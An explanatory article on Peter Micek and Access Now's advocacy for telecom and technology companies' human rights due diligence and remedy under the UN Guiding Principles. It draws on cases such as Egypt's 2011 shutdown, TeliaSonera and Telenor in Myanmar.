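# Peter Micek on technology companies' human rights due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles

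## Who Peter Micek is and what the UN Guiding Principles ask of companies

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 principles on how governments and companies should prevent and repair the harm businesses do to people's rights. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of member states, endorsed them in June 2011. They apply to companies of every size and industry. Peter Micek, a lawyer at the digital rights organisation Access Now, has argued since the early 2010s that phone and internet companies should follow them. He thinks these companies should study the risks they create, consult the people affected and repair the harm they help cause.

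### Peter Micek

Micek is General Counsel and UN Policy Manager at Access Now, according to his staff profile there, *Peter Micek, Esq*. The UN Global Compact, a UN initiative for businesses, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center list him as UN Advocacy Manager, probably an older title for the same job. He came to law from journalism. He studied political science and journalism at Northwestern University and spent five years leading youth and ethnic media development at New America Media in San Francisco, his home city. As a law student at the University of San Francisco, he defended independent journalists, and in 2010 he published an article criticising the surveillance of at-risk communities.

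His early work at Access Now dealt with telecommunications companies (telcos) and dates from the time of the Telco Remedy Plan, a proposal for how telcos should remedy the harm they help cause. According to a biography at the University of Oklahoma College of Law, he headed the organisation's policy team on business and human rights, where he dealt directly with companies, campaigned and litigated. He now leads the legal arm, which brings strategic lawsuits and supports civil society groups. At the UN he works on spyware, censorship, internet shutdowns and digital identity programmes. He also teaches internet governance at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs.

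### Where the Guiding Principles came from

Ruggie (2011) recounted in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* that an earlier UN attempt had failed. A group of experts under the old Commission on Human Rights drafted a text called the Norms. It would have given companies, directly under international law, the same range of duties that states accept when they ratify human rights treaties. Businesses and advocacy groups fought over it, few governments supported it, and the Commission declined to act. In 2005 the Commission asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a Special Representative to start again, and he appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard professor.

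Ruggie spent his first years gathering evidence on alleged abuses and on what the law already required. In 2008 he made a single recommendation, that the Council support a framework with three pillars:

- The state has a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, companies included, through policy, regulation and the courts.
- The company has a responsibility to respect human rights. It should avoid infringing them, and it should deal with any harm in which it is involved.
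- Victims should have better access to remedy, in court or outside it. Remedy means whatever counteracts or makes good the harm, such as an apology, compensation or a guarantee that it will not happen again.

The Council welcomed the framework unanimously and gave Ruggie until 2011 to turn it into practical recommendations. By January 2011 he had held 47 international consultations. Ten companies tried out the due diligence provisions internally, and pilot projects in five industries tested the criteria for complaint procedures. The draft received about 100 written submissions.

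Governments discussed the Guiding Principles but never negotiated them line by line, so their standing was uncertain. Backer's (2024) commentary quotes Ruggie's later recollection that "verbs in UN resolutions matter for legitimacy purposes". The UN had never used the verb "endorse" for a text that governments had not negotiated themselves, but Ruggie proposed it to the governments sponsoring his mandate, and the resolution used it.

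Endorsement did not make the Guiding Principles legally binding on companies, and Ruggie wrote into the text that it should not be read as creating new obligations under international law. Legal liability for a harm remains mostly a matter for national law, so a customer whose phone company ignores the Guiding Principles cannot sue on them alone; she needs a statute, a contract or some other legal ground. But Ruggie described the responsibility to respect rights as a global standard of expected conduct, which goes beyond obeying national law and applies whether or not the state meets its own obligations. Advocates like Micek rely heavily on that point, since many of the companies they deal with can truthfully reply that they broke no law.

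### Due diligence, step by step

A company should have a policy commitment, a due diligence process and a way of repairing harm. In ordinary business, due diligence means checking a deal for hidden risks before signing it. Human rights due diligence is continuous and focuses on risks to rights holders. These are the people whose rights the company's activities may affect, whether or not they are its customers. A company may make this part of its existing risk management as long as it looks beyond risks to itself.

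The first step is a policy commitment, a public statement of what the company expects from its staff, its business partners and others directly linked to its products. The company's most senior leaders approve the statement, which draws on expert advice. A statement alone changes little, so Ruggie wanted companies to build it into their working procedures, including financial incentives for staff and lobbying where human rights are at stake.

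Next the company assesses the harm it is already involved in and the harm that might come. Ruggie described the purpose as understanding "the specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". The company works out who may be affected, which rights are relevant and how the planned activity could damage those rights. It should talk directly to the people concerned or, if it cannot, to independent experts and human rights defenders. Ruggie called for a new assessment before the company enters a market, launches a product or changes a major policy, and when conditions in a country change, for example through rising social tension. He also called for periodic assessments after that.

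The company then has to act on what it found. Someone with enough authority must be responsible for the problem, and budgets and decision-making must allow a response. Many assessments could fail to change anything at this stage, for example if the human rights staff write a good report but the sales team never has to read it.

The company then tracks whether its response worked, using figures, audits, surveys and reports from affected people. Finally, it communicates its response. If its work carries a risk of severe harm, it should report formally, with enough information for an outsider to judge whether the response was adequate. Ruggie made exceptions for commercial confidentiality and for cases where publication would endanger someone.

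No large company can do all of this at once for everything it sells, so it may have to rank its problems. Under the Guiding Principles, the ranking depends on the severity of the harm to people, not on profit or bad publicity. Severity means how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone.

Good due diligence may help a company in court, because the company can show that it took every reasonable step. But Ruggie warned companies not to assume that due diligence would automatically clear them.

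### Causing, contributing and being linked

How much a company must do about a harm depends on how it is involved. A company that causes a harm through its own activities should stop or prevent it, and help repair any harm already done. A company that contributes to a harm alongside others should end its contribution, use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm, and help with the repair. Leverage means the ability to change the wrongful behaviour of whoever is doing the harm.

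A company can also be directly linked to a harm it did not contribute to, when a business partner or customer causes the harm in connection with the company's products or services. The company should still try to prevent or reduce the harm. It does not have to provide a remedy itself, though it may choose to help provide one.

Suppose the police order Northline, an invented mobile operator, to hand over a journalist's call records. Northline complies, and the police use the records to find her source and jail him without trial. On a natural reading, Northline has contributed to the harm, because it helped the police by handing over the records. If Northline's managers had published the records themselves, Northline would have caused the damage to her privacy. If the police had instead taken the records from an outside billing firm, without any help or carelessness from Northline, Northline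 would be directly linked to the harm through that firm.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a company contributed to a harm or is only linked to it. Companies have an interest in saying they are only linked, because they are then not expected to provide remedy. Ruggie made that position somewhat harder to defend by counting omissions as well as actions among a company's activities. If Northline knew that the billing firm was careless with records and did nothing, it would have difficulty claiming that it had no part in what followed.

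Northline will also say that it had no choice. Under Principle 23, a company should comply with the law wherever it operates. Where that law conflicts with human rights, the company should look for ways to honour those rights as far as it can, and be able to show that it tried. Ruggie did not specify the steps. Northline might insist on a written order, hand over nothing beyond what the order covers, challenge it in court, or tell the journalist if the law allows.

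As a last resort, a company that has no leverage and no way of gaining any should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm its departure would do. This test is awkward for a phone company because it can't operate in a country without dealing with the government. Leaving means selling or closing the network, and its customers may end up with an operator more obedient to the government or with no service at all. If a company stays while the abuse continues, Ruggie expected it to keep working to reduce the harm and to accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

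### What makes a complaint procedure effective

A grievance mechanism is a procedure through which affected people can complain and seek remedy. Companies should set one up or join one, for two reasons. It brings problems to light that the company's own assessments missed, and it allows the company to settle them before they grow. It must not be used to keep people out of court. In Principle 31 Ruggie set out eight criteria:

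- Legitimate: the people it is meant for trust it, and someone answers for its fairness.
- Accessible: those people know about it, and they get help with obstacles such as language, cost or fear of reprisal.
- Predictable: the steps, the likely timetable and the possible outcomes are clear in advance.
- Equitable: complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on fair terms.
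- Transparent: the parties hear how their case is going, and the public learns enough about the mechanism's results to have confidence in it.
- Rights-compatible: the outcomes accord with internationally recognised human rights.
- A source of continuous learning: the operators use past complaints to prevent new ones.
- Based on engagement and dialogue: the company consults the likely users about the design and settles complaints by talking with them.

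The first seven apply to any mechanism outside the courts, whether a state or a private body runs it. The eighth is for mechanisms that companies help run. Ruggie argued that a bad mechanism can be worse than none, because people who complain and get nowhere feel more powerless than before.

### Why technology companies are a hard case

A company with millions of users in a hundred countries often doesn't know who is in danger, whereas a mining company can usually name the villages next to its mine. The UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR) addressed this problem in *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2022), a report that the Human Rights Council had requested. The report drew on 37 written submissions and a two-day meeting of experts, and its stated aim was to demonstrate the value of the Guiding Principles. Nobody audited the companies, so it is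 best read as a record of what governments, companies and rights groups said.

OHCHR found that many technology companies have no direct relationship with the groups most at risk, especially in the global South. They turn instead to a small number of civil society organisations, which tire of the repeated requests. It is also hard to decide what to examine when one company may offer dozens of products to very different people. The advocacy organisation Global Partners Digital, or GPD (2022), argued in a joint submission that companies should choose products, users and settings for closer study by the severity of the potential harm, which is also Ruggie's rule, and should be open about how they choose.

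The harm is often hard to see. OHCHR pointed out that most of it appears only once people use the product. Customers may cause it, such as an employer who monitors and intimidates staff through social media or a state that spies on people unlawfully. The harm also extends well beyond privacy and free expression, the two rights technology companies tend to think of first. OHCHR's examples were police AI tools that could lead to arbitrary arrest and rental platforms that could raise housing costs.

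Some harm comes from how a company makes its money. OHCHR's *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks*, a paper from its B-Tech project on technology companies, gives the example of social media systems that promote whatever keeps people on the site. These systems can spread abusive content without anyone intending it. No single decision looks like an abuse, so a company that waits for complaints about particular incidents will miss the cause. A newer OHCHR report, summarised in CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, extends this concern to AI systems, whose opacity makes harm harder to notice or challenge and whose effects can build up across whole groups.

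The submissions indicated that technology companies publish little detail about how they carry out due diligence, and OHCHR found it difficult to assess whether the process works as a result. Some companies had begun to publish transparency reports, while others, including surveillance companies, were becoming more secretive. Even when a harm comes to light, so many companies may have contributed to the product that victims cannot tell which of them should provide a remedy. OHCHR's *Access to remedy and the technology sector* discusses this problem.

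The first pillar of the Guiding Principles gives states the duty to protect human rights, but in the technology industry states often order companies to act against those rights. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital rights groups, reviewed the first five years of the Guiding Principles in *Business and Digital Rights*. It found that more governments than ever were pressing companies to censor and that network shutdowns were becoming routine in many countries. OHCHR recorded concern about the sale of surveillance and facial recognition technology to state agencies, and about new laws that make it harder for companies to respect their users' rights. Such laws may define forbidden content vaguely, set short deadlines for removing it and make a company's employees liable if it fails to comply.

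## Assessing risks and consulting the people affected

In early 2011 Access Now, then called Access, wrote a five-step guide for telecom companies, partly in response to how several of them had answered government demands during the Arab Spring uprisings in the Middle East and North Africa. The *Telco Action Plan*, released in March 2012, expanded the guide to ten steps with help from the law firm Foley Hoag and FairPensions. Much of the inspiration came from the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a body of companies, rights groups, investors and academics that sets and assesses standards on free expression and privacy. No individual signed the plan, so it represents the organisation's position, not specifically Micek's.

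### Before a telco enters a country

Under the plan, before a telco starts doing business in a country, it should find out what the government could order it to do. It should talk to local and international groups, independent human rights experts and lawyers who know the country. Together they should review any law that would let the government cut off service, demand user data or block content. They should check whether the law is vague, too broad or unavailable to the public, whether its purpose is legitimate, and whether its methods are necessary and proportionate to that purpose. The telco should publish as much of this assessment as it can and avoid countries where the restrictions are egregious.

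The telco should then look at its operating licence, which sets the government's terms for running a network. Access Now wanted telcos to negotiate protections for users into these licences, refuse any clause giving the state unrestricted "backdoor" access to the network, and narrow the grounds on which a government can use a "kill switch", a legal or technical power to shut the network down. A telco that already has a bad licence should try to renegotiate it. If the law requires a local partner, the telco should first assess how the deal would affect people's rights (a human rights impact assessment) and use the results to shape the contract.

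The timing makes sense because a company can walk away at much less cost before it has signed anything than after it has built thousands of towers. The weakness is competition, because a government with several bidders can pick the one that asks for the least.

### When the order arrives

Access Now wrote that telcos should "presumptively" reject requests to restrict users' access, expression or privacy. Refusal is the starting point, and the government has to give reasons for anything else. A telco would handle a request roughly like this:

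1. It checks the paperwork. The request should be in writing, explain its legal basis, name the official making it and rest on a valid court order or warrant.
2. It looks for ways to avoid or limit compliance, such as negotiation, joint advocacy with other groups, a lawsuit or, in the end, open resistance.
3. It reviews the request with its own human rights experts and with lawyers. It rejects anything that breaks local law. If the request is vague, it reads it narrowly, asks for clarification or challenges it in court.
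4. If it does comply, it does so in the least restrictive way and for the shortest time possible.
5. It publishes its response as far as the law allows. It also reviews from time to time whether it should still be operating in the country.

The hardest requests are those that local law permits but international human rights law does not. For these, the telco should weigh the risks to people of complying against the legal and operational risks of resisting, and it should push back. Access Now did not say what the telco should do if pushing back fails. The plan also says that the telco may have to skip some steps in an emergency, if it believes in good faith that there is a specific, credible threat to someone's life or to its employees' security.

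### The Egyptian shutdown of January 2011

Access Now applied the plan to Egypt, where mass protests had begun on 25 January 2011. On the evening of Thursday 27 January, officials in Hosni Mubarak's government ordered the country's three mobile operators (Vodafone Egypt, Mobinil and Etisalat) and four main internet providers to switch off their services. All of them promptly complied, without warning their customers.

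The next day the mobile operators issued short statements saying that they had suspended service on government orders and that their licences left them no choice. They did not publish the licences, so customers could not check this.

On 29 January the government let the operators restore voice calls but not text messages or data. It then made them send unattributed pro-government texts to their subscribers. None of the operators resisted at first. Vodafone refused a later request after consulting the US and British governments, and the Egyptian government stopped asking. Internet service returned on 2 February and text messaging on 5 February. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

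Access Now thought the companies' mistakes began years earlier. Before investing in Egypt, they should have studied the human rights risks with local and international groups. Once they decided to invest, they should have reviewed their licences, drawn up procedures for handling government requests, and lobbied against the state's power to shut down networks.

Access Now argued that the companies should have rejected any spoken order during the crisis and demanded a written one that gave its legal basis. They should then have sought allies, including other telecom companies and the Arab League, and finished an internal review before deciding anything. Access Now was confident that this review would have found the shutdown unnecessary, disproportionate and without a legitimate purpose. It concluded, on the information it had, that the companies should not have complied. If specific threats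 to staff forced them to, they should have complied as narrowly and briefly as possible, kept emergency calls working and tried to warn customers. They should have resisted sending the texts or, failing that, insisted on naming the officials behind them. But Access Now praised them for shutting down in a way that allowed a quick restart, and for offering free services at the height of the unrest.

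Vodafone's experience with the text messages is the best evidence that a refusal could have worked, but it is limited. Vodafone had consulted two foreign governments by then, and it was refusing to send a message, a much smaller step than keeping a whole network running against the state's orders. The companies also complied within hours, and it is hard to see how anyone could complete the plan's steps in one evening without preparation. The advice about preparation is therefore more convincing than the advice about what to do on the night.

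A second case in the plan, from Pakistan, supports this. In October 2011 the telecoms regulator told mobile operators that it planned to censor text messages. On 14 November it gave them a week to block any message containing one of 1,695 words or phrases, including "deposit" and "lotion". The operators had already sent in comments through their lawyers. They now objected publicly, along with the press and civil society groups, and within a week the regulator was calling its order "preliminary advice", though it still intended to draw up a shorter list. The Pakistani operators had public support and a month's notice, while the Egyptian operators, as far as the plan shows, had no warning. Access Now's main complaint about Pakistan was that the operators had kept their comments private.

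### Whom to ask, and how

The plan tells companies to consult "stakeholders" but leaves open how a company with hundreds of millions of users should choose them. BSR, a nonprofit consultancy with more than 250 member companies, tried to answer that in a September 2014 working paper that Microsoft commissioned and paid for. *Legitimate and Meaningful Stakeholder Engagement in Human Rights Due Diligence* (Allison-Hope and Natour, 2014) drew on discussions with more than 80 experts and on about 15 assessments that BSR had done for technology companies. In all of the assessments, engaging with rights holders in the way the Guiding Principles envisage was "very difficult to achieve in practice". BSR earns money from this kind of work, so it had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

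Consulting the people affected is difficult partly because technology companies have so many users. Facebook alone had 1.28 billion monthly users at the time, and most of them would never suffer serious harm through using it. The few who might, such as dissidents, are hard to find and often don't want to be found. A company can survey its users online, but people in danger are less likely to answer questions about human rights. The results also depend on whom the company consults. When BSR worked on Myanmar, local people were mostly positive about foreign technology companies investing there, while international organisations were mostly sceptical.

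Allison-Hope and Natour recommended talking both to rights holders and to groups that can speak for them. Companies should look for people who have already suffered rights violations, such as activists imprisoned for their writing. A company can find genuine representatives by starting with one trusted person, asking whom that person trusts, and so on. It should be wary of organisations that look independent but depend on the government.

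Timing also makes consultation difficult, because it is most useful before a company makes a decision, when the company most wants to keep its plans private. Some of the people BSR interviewed thought a company could discuss the general topic without revealing its plans. Others replied that the details of a technology matter so much that a general discussion could miss the point. Allison-Hope and Natour thought details were sometimes essential, as in the choice of a business partner. They suggested that in such cases the company could hire a trusted outsider, bound by a confidentiality agreement, to raise the concerns that rights holders would raise. They called this "far from perfect", but they had seen it lead to new protections in contracts.

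### Micek and Massé's reply

Micek and Massé (2014) responded to BSR's paper for Access that November with a brief, *Consulting Users the Right(s) Way*, which they summarised in Access Now's post *Stakeholder engagement*. They thought BSR's paper was strong but left too much control with the company.

In their view, rights holders should help set the agenda. Either side should be able to start a conversation, so people outside the company always need to know whom to contact. Companies should pay for the logistics of taking part or let people join remotely. The talks should deal with specific issues and continue over the years instead of ending when the product launches. The findings should reach decision-makers. One campaigner had told BSR about meetings with a company's policy and compliance staff when its engineers held the real power.

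They also objected to companies hiding behind consultants. The Access Now post goes further than the brief and advises companies to avoid third-party intermediaries, such as PR firms, when they consult the people affected. That would rule out BSR's trusted outsider, at least as a replacement for direct talks. The objection is good when a company uses a consultant to keep critics at a distance, but weaker when, without one, nobody would raise human rights before the contract is signed.

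BSR had already written that consultation must be safe for the people who take part. Micek and Massé's most practical addition was to ask how the company would protect what it learned about them, and to recommend that it collect as little personal information as possible and encrypt it well. If Northline, the invented mobile operator, interviews ten dissidents before launching a service and keeps the recordings, the police could search those recordings for the dissidents' names.

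Some of their criticism was unfair. The post faults BSR for focusing on short-term engagement, but Allison-Hope and Natour had discussed standing advisory panels. It also faults BSR for recommending training only for certain staff, but the two had proposed specialised training on top of general training for everyone.

The post also misstates BSR's advice on secrecy. Micek and Massé objected that BSR "recommends conducting stakeholder engagement in secret", and argued that "transparency and security are not at odds". In a passage on how GNI members learn to trust each other, BSR had quoted one participant as saying that engagement on "hot topics is often best done in secret". It called this participant a rights holder in the text and a human rights expert in the margin. BSR itself advised companies to be open about how they pick participants, to share the notes with them, and to publish at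 least a summary when full disclosure would be dangerous.

Still, the participant was right that openness can sometimes put people at risk. Northline could usually publish what it asked, what it heard and what it changed without naming anyone, and then Micek and Massé would be right that openness endangers no one. But if only four people in the country write about police surveillance, even an anonymous summary might identify them. The participant also worried about harm to the companies, which is a much weaker reason for secrecy because it could include ordinary embarrassment. Transparency and security are therefore usually compatible, but in a small, dangerous country a company may have to choose between them.

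Company practice since then is hard to judge. Digital Watch's *Better products and policies through stakeholder engagement* summarises a later workshop on consultation, where Charles Bradley described how Google had consulted accessibility experts about a search feature. Richard Wingfield pointed out that EU rules now require companies to consult as part of their risk assessments. Consulting accessibility experts is useful, but it is far easier than finding dissidents who fear their government.

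### Satellite internet

Micek has worked on satellite internet since at least November 2020, when he was the first-named organiser of a workshop at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, *The promises and perils of satellite internet* (IGF, 2020). His main text on the subject is a paper with three Access Now colleagues in *Holding Space for Human Rights* (Anthonio, Micek et al., 2025). The paper deals mostly with networks of hundreds or thousands of satellites in low orbits, of which Starlink is by far the largest. These networks can reach places without cables or towers, and people in Sudan and Myanmar have turned to satellites to get around internet shutdowns.

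Satellite networks carry different risks from ordinary phone networks. A terminal on the ground is easy to locate precisely, so it could reveal where a group is hiding. Aid workers and civilians may share a network with soldiers, and an armed force could mistake them for combatants. A single company could also pull out of a country or raise its prices, leaving people who depend on it without an alternative. Anthonio and colleagues found that no provider had shared any plan to let independent auditors check its encryption.

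They asked satellite and internet companies to:

- adopt human rights policies based on the Guiding Principles, the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and the Geneva Conventions;
- be open and consistent about how they decide on partnerships and procurement with states and local providers;
- invest in due diligence on encryption, lawful interception, data protection and net neutrality (the equal treatment of internet traffic), and refuse to take part in unlawful surveillance or censorship;
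- adapt their practices for wars and disasters, in close coordination with the communities affected;
- keep regular, open channels for aid and human rights workers to report threats.

This is less detailed than the Telco Action Plan, which sets out step by step how a company should handle a government order. Satellite companies get such orders too, sometimes indirectly. At Iran's urging, a board of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, required the United States and Norway to have Starlink terminals in Iran disabled. Starlink then deleted Iranian users' accounts. Anthonio and colleagues reported this but did not say what Starlink should have done instead. They also expected governments to make satellite companies lease capacity to national telcos, which would bring back the problems of 2011.

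Access Now invited satellite providers and regulators to its discussions at the Internet Governance Forum and at RightsCon, its own conference, but the authors reported that these efforts "have not been reciprocated".

### AI companies

Micek's staff page also lists a February 2025 submission on AI, but Access Now addressed it to the UN, and it asks almost nothing of companies. The UN was planning an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Access Now's *Submission to the United Nations (UN) to identify the terms of reference* (2025) asks for a panel that gathers evidence, makes no policy recommendations, and carries out human rights due diligence and impact assessments in line with the Guiding Principles. This is a loose use of "due diligence", because a scientific panel has no products or customers of its own to examine. Presumably Access Now meant that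 the panel should study AI's effects with the same questions in mind. Its request most relevant to companies' own conduct is that the dialogue help define suitable policies on due diligence, prevention and redress. The panel now exists, and its co-chair, Maria Ressa, has briefed member states, according to a United Nations transcript.

The dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026. Franco Giandana Gigena, a policy analyst, delivered Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026). He criticised "a handful of companies" for putting faster AI development ahead of every other concern, and called for binding legal standards on surveillance technology and AI and a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of the laws of war or human rights law.

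Access Now's most detailed demands on AI companies concern war and appear in its *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, published on 15 June 2026. Access Now wrote the statement with Amnesty International, according to Access Now's *Sign on form for statement on AI in warfare*. The published signatories are 137 organisations and 165 individuals, including many Google employees. They want companies to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, and to refuse contracts with armed forces that commit "possible violations" of international law. They also want companies to withhold AI, including large language models, even for non-lethal military decisions until there is real accountability and human control.

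The signatories base part of this on what the Guiding Principles expect of companies that contribute to a harm or are linked to it. But the Guiding Principles treat ending a relationship as a last resort, while the signatories want companies to refuse at the outset because, they argue, a company may lose its leverage once it has signed. As evidence they cite Anthropic's standoff with the US government, and reports that Google and Amazon suspended their usual terms of service in contracts with Israel. The Telco Action Plan similarly reasons that a company should settle the terms before it goes in.

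The argument about leverage is strong, but the demand is very broad. Few large armed forces are free of "possible" violations, so a company that followed the demand literally could work for almost none of them. The signatories also reject the usual compromise of having a person approve each strike, because they think approval becomes a formality when strikes happen so quickly. They cite reports of nearly 2,000 targets struck in Iran within 48 hours, but concede that much about AI's precise role there remains unclear.

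Little of this position can be shown to be Micek's own. The AI submission has no named author. Micek is one of two contacts on Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2025) about the same UN plans, but Laura O'Brien, a colleague on the legal team, delivered it. He is not among the individuals who signed the warfare statement. Its press release, Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, quotes Marwa Fatafta, Daniel Leufer and Giulio Coppi, who co-wrote the satellite paper with him. Micek manages the organisation's UN policy work and may well have helped with the UN texts, but the satellite paper is the only one of these recent publications that names him as an author.

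## Remedy for people who have been harmed

Access Now wrote the Telco Action Plan mainly to prevent harm. A year later, Micek and Landale (2013), in *Forgotten Pillar*, addressed what a telco owes people who have been harmed. Their Telco Remedy Plan is better evidence of Micek's own views than the Action Plan, because he and his colleague Jeff Landale are its named authors.

### Why remedy was forgotten

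Companies and their advisers had written a good deal about the second pillar of the Guiding Principles, the responsibility to respect rights, but very little about the third, access to remedy. BSR's guide to applying the Guiding Principles in the technology industry didn't mention remedy. The Telecommunications Industry Dialogue, a group of telecom companies, had promised only to "examine" options for grievance mechanisms.

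The Guiding Principles also give states, and above all their courts, most of the responsibility for remedy. This works badly when the state ordered the abuse. If the police use Northline's call records to find and jail a journalist's source, the source has to seek justice from the government that jailed him. Micek and Landale thought a telco had to offer remedy where the courts could not, though they did not want telcos to replace the courts. In its launch post for the plan, Access Now said complaint hotlines support the courts by collecting evidence and settling some disputes early.

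The harm is also hard to put a value on. Lost privacy is less visible than an oil spill, and in 2013 there was little case law on how much blame a telco bears for an arrest or torture when it supplied the data. Governments had also often shielded telcos from liability. Micek and Landale thought courts could probably apply the ordinary law of negligence.

### The ten steps

Steps 1 to 3 are about procedure, and steps 4 to 10 are the remedies themselves:

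1. Make remedy part of due diligence. Before entering a country or offering a new service, the telco checks whether the courts work and whether the law, its licence or its partners would stand in a victim's way. If they would, and it has no leverage to change this, it should reconsider its plans.
2. Set up a grievance mechanism that people can find and use safely. The telco advertises it, protects complainants from reprisals and keeps their identities confidential. It also looks for harm itself, for example by auditing its records after a shutdown, and publishes regular figures on government requests.
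3. Answer quickly. Serious complaints go to senior managers, complainants can appeal, and users learn why their service stopped.
4. Investigate, and stop or change the harmful activity.
5. Interview the staff involved to find out whether they broke the policy or the policy itself failed. Then retrain them or rewrite it.
6. Preserve evidence, and publish it when appropriate.
7. Acknowledge the harm and apologise, after consulting the people affected.
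8. Submit to an independent investigation, or to continuing oversight if the abuse has recurred or the problem is systemic.
9. Join regional or industry bodies that deal with telcos' part in systemic violations.
10. Compensate victims and their communities.

Micek and Landale ordered the remedies from least to most burdensome for the telco, and did not expect every step to fit every case. Steps 4, 5, 8 and 9 mostly protect future customers. The Guiding Principles count a guarantee of non-repetition as remedy, but measures such as retraining staff do little for someone already in prison.

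Micek and Landale also wrote that in many cases an explanation and a promise to stop may be enough. Their evidence was a news report about Facebook users in Tajikistan who had proposed boycotting their mobile operators. An explanation might well satisfy someone who lost access to a website for a week, but it would hardly satisfy a torture victim.

Step 6 is for victims who can't get justice now but might later. A government may deny that it ordered any surveillance, and the telco may hold the only proof. But stored data can also put people in danger. *The Telenor Myanmar scandal*, by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, describes a human rights defender, Ko Ye, who asked Telenor to delete his records before Myanmar's military government could get them. Telenor refused. SOMO supports Ko Ye's case. A sensible reading of step 6 is that Northline should keep the police order and a note of who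 approved it, preferably outside the country, and as little of the journalist's call history as it can.

Under step 2, a telecom company may also place its complaints body in another country with stronger civil and political protections. Local police can't easily raid an office abroad or intimidate its staff. But a distant body is harder for people to reach, so Micek and Landale recommended the nearest suitable place.

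For step 10, Micek and Landale suggested an industry fund modelled on the International Criminal Court's Trust Fund for Victims, which pays court-ordered compensation and also gives victims broader support. The Trust Fund's money comes from fines, forfeited assets and voluntary contributions. A telecom fund could draw on telcos, foundations, governments and investors. This would help when several companies share the blame or when the responsible one has left. But the Trust Fund relies on a court to decide who is guilty and who is owed money, and a telecom fund would need another way to decide. Micek and Landale did not specify one, or say how much each company should pay. Telcos that had taken care to avoid harm might well object to paying for harm caused by others.

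### Does remedy save money?

Micek and Landale tried to persuade companies that remedy is in their interest. A telecom company that ignores complaints risks lawsuits, boycotts, sanctions and a falling share price, and its executives lose time dealing with the scandal. They argued that a grievance mechanism catches problems while they are still cheap to fix.

They admitted that nobody had studied or quantified the costs of inaction in telecoms. Their evidence that grievance mechanisms lower costs included World Bank guidance and an ombudsman's guide for development projects, and their study of executives' time covered mining and oil companies. Those industries are a poor guide to telecoms. Angry villagers can block the road to a mine, which then loses money every day until it settles. A telco can ignore its victims for years at little cost, because they live far apart, often don't know that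 it handed over their data, and may be in prison.

The telecom examples are weak too. MTN's shares fell 6% after a lawsuit, but the plaintiff was another telecom company, Turkcell. The chief executive of the Swedish company TeliaSonera resigned, but over a corruption investigation. The business case is therefore strongest for a company that expects its conduct to be exposed. A better argument, from the Guiding Principles, is that a company that contributed to a harm should help repair it whether or not this saves money.

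### TeliaSonera

In 2012 the Swedish television programme *Uppdrag Granskning* reported that TeliaSonera, which had 170 million subscribers, was giving security services in several former Soviet countries direct access to its networks. With direct access, a security service can search the network itself, so the company has no individual order to check or refuse. The services could read messages, see subscriber data and locate phones. News reports linked this access to the arrest of opposition members, and the programme identified some of the victims.

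Micek and Landale compared the company's response with their ten steps:

- Step 1: TeliaSonera reviewed the interception rules in the region and asked Turkcell, which co-owned the subsidiaries, to do the same.
- Step 3: it promised to publicise shutdowns and blocked content where confidentiality rules allowed.
- Steps 4 and 5: it committed itself to human rights impact assessments, and moved decisions on major government requests from local managers to a higher level.
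- Step 8: it accepted two outside reviews. A law firm, Mannheimer Swartling, faulted it for entering Uzbekistan without due diligence but found that it had broken no laws. The Danish Institute for Human Rights reviewed its impact assessment.
- Step 9: it took a leading role in the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue.

This account is generous because it relies largely on the company's own press releases and reports, and because the law firm was investigating corruption, not surveillance. Even so, Micek and Landale found nothing to credit under steps 2, 6, 7 and 10, which cover complaints, evidence, apology and compensation. They concluded that it "remains unclear whether the efforts reach those affected". They wanted TeliaSonera to contact the people who had come forward, give them somewhere to complain in Sweden or the region, publish the Danish institute's assessment, and pay compensation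 where necessary.

In 2017 the company, which had become Telia in 2016, agreed to pay about $965 million to settle bribery cases over Uzbekistan with the American and Dutch authorities. The settlement undercut the law firm's finding, but none of the money went to the people whose phones the security services had monitored.

### Leaving a country or selling the business

Micek and Landale treated withdrawal as a last resort because people depend on their phones. A telecom company should consider it when its operations directly contribute to systematic, continuing abuse. It should ask how serious the abuse is, how much its operations contribute, whether users can get a remedy, whether it could suspend service temporarily without lasting harm to them, and what sanctions it faces. It should also ask whether a credible threat to leave would make the government back down. Staff safety matters a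 great deal, but both staying and leaving can endanger staff. Micek and Landale did not weight these factors and asked others to research them further.

They objected more firmly to "disposal", their term for selling or spinning off a controversial business instead of ending the abuse. The people already harmed get nothing, and the abuse can continue under the new owner. Victims find it harder to tell who is responsible, especially as the new company is often privately held and publishes less information. The public may still associate the seller with the business after the sale.

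Telia's exit supports the objection. It announced in 2015 that it would leave the region, and in 2018 it sold its Uzbek business to a state agency, its Azerbaijani business to a state-owned company and its Kazakh business to a state-controlled operator. Micek and Landale had worried about private buyers escaping scrutiny, but a sale to a government-controlled buyer is worse for anyone that government is watching.

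### Telenor in Myanmar

Telenor, a telecom company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, won its licence in Myanmar in 2013, the same year as the Remedy Plan, and built up about 18 million customers. On 1 February 2021 the army seized power. Telenor considered handing back its licence, switching off the network or selling the business. On 8 July it announced that it would sell the business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million.

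On 12 August Access Now and 44 other organisations asked Telenor's board to cancel or pause the sale. Access Now's *Halt the sale! Telenor exiting Myanmar risks human rights* called the sale a "disposal" and cited the Remedy Plan. In October Access Now (2021) wrote to the board again. Its executive director, Brett Solomon, who signed the letter, warned that the army could abuse the customer data Telenor was about to transfer, and that M1 might bring in or sell to worse owners and would probably obey orders to intercept calls.

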